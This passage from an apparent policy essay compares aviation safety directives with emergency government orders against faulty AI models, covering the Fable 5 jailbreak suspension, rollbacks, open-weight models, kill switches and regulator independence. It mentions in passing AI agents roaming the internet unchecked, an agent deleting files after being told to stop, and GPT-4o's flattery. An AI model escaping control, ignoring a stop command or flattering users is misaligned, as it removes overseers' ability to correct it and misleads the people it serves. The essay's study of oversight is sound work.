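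Anthropic is drafting a scale for that purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. The scale is a sensible start, though it would be used to rate the products of the companies that wrote it.

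### One change for every user

An airworthiness directive must allow time for thousands of aircraft to pass through workshops, whereas Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for all its customers within hours. For a hosted model, the deadline only has to give the developer time to prepare the correction, so a long deadline is hard to justify.

A bad correction spreads as fast as a good one, as the GPT-4o update did. An order should let the developer try a new filter on a small share of users while a temporary limit protects the rest. It must also cover the cloud companies that sell access to the same models. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic still had to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's services.

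The harm to business customers is a good reason to avoid withdrawing a model. Legion LegalTech, which used Anthropic's models, told a court that losing access was eroding its viability. CEPA, a policy research group, complained that the order came with no warning or transition period and hurt cyber defenders, who lost access too. EASA's A320 order allowed flights to a workshop, and an AI order could let customers finish jobs already under way or keep using a model under closer monitoring. The first users readmitted to Mythos 5 were vetted organizations and their staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce could have exempted them from the start.

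A return to an earlier version, which worked for the A320 and for GPT-4o, is possible only if the developer still has that version ready to run. The earlier version must also be safer in other respects. Anthropic said that tests had found Fable 5's safeguards more effective than those of any earlier model, so sending all users back to an older one might have made some misuse easier. In the draft order, version 3.1 has a good record on the stop button, but version 3.2 may have corrected other faults that would return, so the regulator should ask for a list of them. It could also require developers to keep each replaced version available for, say, three months, which would take up some of their computing capacity.

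Any order also assumes that the developer can carry it out. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) argues for requiring a kill switch by law, citing the OpenAI agents that roamed the internet unchecked for four days during the Hugging Face attack. Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article against Lieu's bill, treats an AI that locks out its own operators as science fiction. A developer could settle part of the argument by rehearsing a shutdown. The experts whom California's governor asked for advice this fall recommend requiring large developers to demonstrate that they can carry out a shutdown.

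### Models that anyone can download

If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, OpenAI could not have rolled it back, as Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out at the time. Users would have kept their copies. An order to the developer of such a model could cover only what the developer still controls, such as its hosted service, the official download page and the next release. It could also require a public warning and corrected parameters.

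Aviation authorities address their directives to operators, and that approach suits open-weight models better. A regulator could order cloud companies to stop serving the faulty version, websites to stop distributing it, and businesses to replace it in their products. These companies can be identified, so the order would protect most ordinary customers. It would miss private copies, and anyone who holds the parameters can remove a filter. National aviation authorities register aircraft, but nobody registers model copies, so the people most likely to misuse a model would also be the hardest to find.

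Orders that bind only hosted models can also push users toward open-weight ones. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that could reproduce the Fable 5 demonstration, and it remained available throughout the suspension. Rasser warns that unpredictable interruptions will drive customers to cheaper Chinese models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, though they think the United States can regulate it better at home. A regulator's best chance to require a safeguard in an open-weight model is before its release.

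### Evidence, comment and appeal

For the stop-button fault, the regulator would need the developer's logs and an independent evaluator who could reproduce the failure. The regulator should also test comparable models from other companies. Such tests might have settled much of the Fable 5 dispute by showing whether the capability was new.

Rasser wants Congress to set up a review agency that could check an urgent claim within 72 hours and impose a temporary measure. The measure would lapse unless independent validation and a written finding followed within 30 days. The burden of proof would stay with the government, and courts could review the result. The draft order takes its expiry clause from this proposal. The FAA's emergency directives don't expire this way, but the FAA has decades of practice in judging cracks in aircraft. A new regulator will make more mistakes, and an expiry date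 limits how long each one lasts.

California may be the first to get such a power. In November the state published recommendations that would let officials halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, an order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and rescind it once the danger passed. An investigation would follow every order. The power is meant for companies that refuse to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

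The proposal has no legal force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes a separate ballot measure that would create a state commission with its own emergency powers. The shutdown power covers only the most extreme cases. It would not cover the fault in the draft order, because an agent that deletes a customer's files after the customer presses "stop" is not an imminent catastrophe.

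Faults of this ordinary kind leave time to hear objections. The regulator could show the developer its evidence and give it a day to point out errors before the order took effect. It could then take public comments for 30 days while the helpers stayed off. Business customers would probably know which products the order would break, just as Jetstar knew which of Boeing's fasteners mechanics could not reuse. If the fault is a jailbreak, the public version of the order should leave out the method, but the developer and the courts must see it.

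Commerce gave Anthropic and its customers no such hearing. Legion LegalTech filed the first lawsuit on June 23, and Commerce lifted the order a week later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the authority to issue it. Export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners, and a user who sends a prompt never sees the model's parameters or code. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. A statute written for such orders would avoid this dispute over authority.

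### Which country would lead?

Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States would be the natural equivalent of a state of design. Its regulator could examine the model, order the correction and send its findings to other governments. Rasser proposes that allies build up to this in stages, first recognizing each other's security evaluations, then agreeing on common tests, and only much later aligning their export controls. He would start with an existing network of ten governments that work on measuring AI.

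The June order shows why allies might hesitate. In aviation, a state of design shares its findings, but Commerce told even Anthropic very little and treated every foreign user as part of the risk. No foreign regulator could have checked Commerce's reasoning or adopted the order at home. Rasser concedes that many allies are trying to depend less on American technology because they find US export decisions unpredictable.

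A lead authority would therefore have to share its evidence, and other countries would have to keep the right to act alone. The European Commission can already evaluate a model and request restrictions, so it could check the US government much as EASA checks the FAA. No US state can ground an aircraft type, but a state order to shut down a model on a Californian company's servers could cut off users around the world. If Congress leaves regulation to the states, one state's officials may end up with the role that the state of design has in aviation.

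### Speed, expertise and politics

Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, nearly all new releases by frontier developers would stop, since no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. This is a fair objection to making withdrawal the only remedy, but a much weaker objection to an order that requires a filter. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent legal process.

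Rasser argues that reviewers could assess a model in 72 hours, even though developers test their own for months, because the reviewers would be checking one specific claim against results they already held from tests before release. That should work for a jailbreak, which an evaluator can repeat in minutes. It is less convincing for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which expert testers sensed but could not measure.

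Expertise is a harder problem. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, calls it "chronically underfunded". The Institute for Progress, another research group, estimates that a properly equipped center would cost about $84 million a year, which a government could easily afford. Even so, the center has carried out more than 40 evaluations. Outside auditors could add capacity, but a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. The California recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors to developers, which would remove some of that pressure.

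Many people in the AI safety community think the center is too exposed to politics to regulate anyone, because the commerce secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. The Fable 5 order in June strengthened that concern. In March the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar capabilities. Days before the order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed giving the government power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

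Rasser replies that the present system is already open to favoritism, since a rival company's private report to a cabinet secretary led to the June order. He would give the agency's leaders fixed, staggered terms, make it publish unclassified findings, and fund it from the budget instead of industry fees. Those protections would help, but a determined president could still pressure the agency. Abuse would be easier to see if the regulator also had to run the same test on competitors' models, and publish which ones failed, before restricting one company's model. Under that rule, the government would have had to restrict either several companies' models in June or none.
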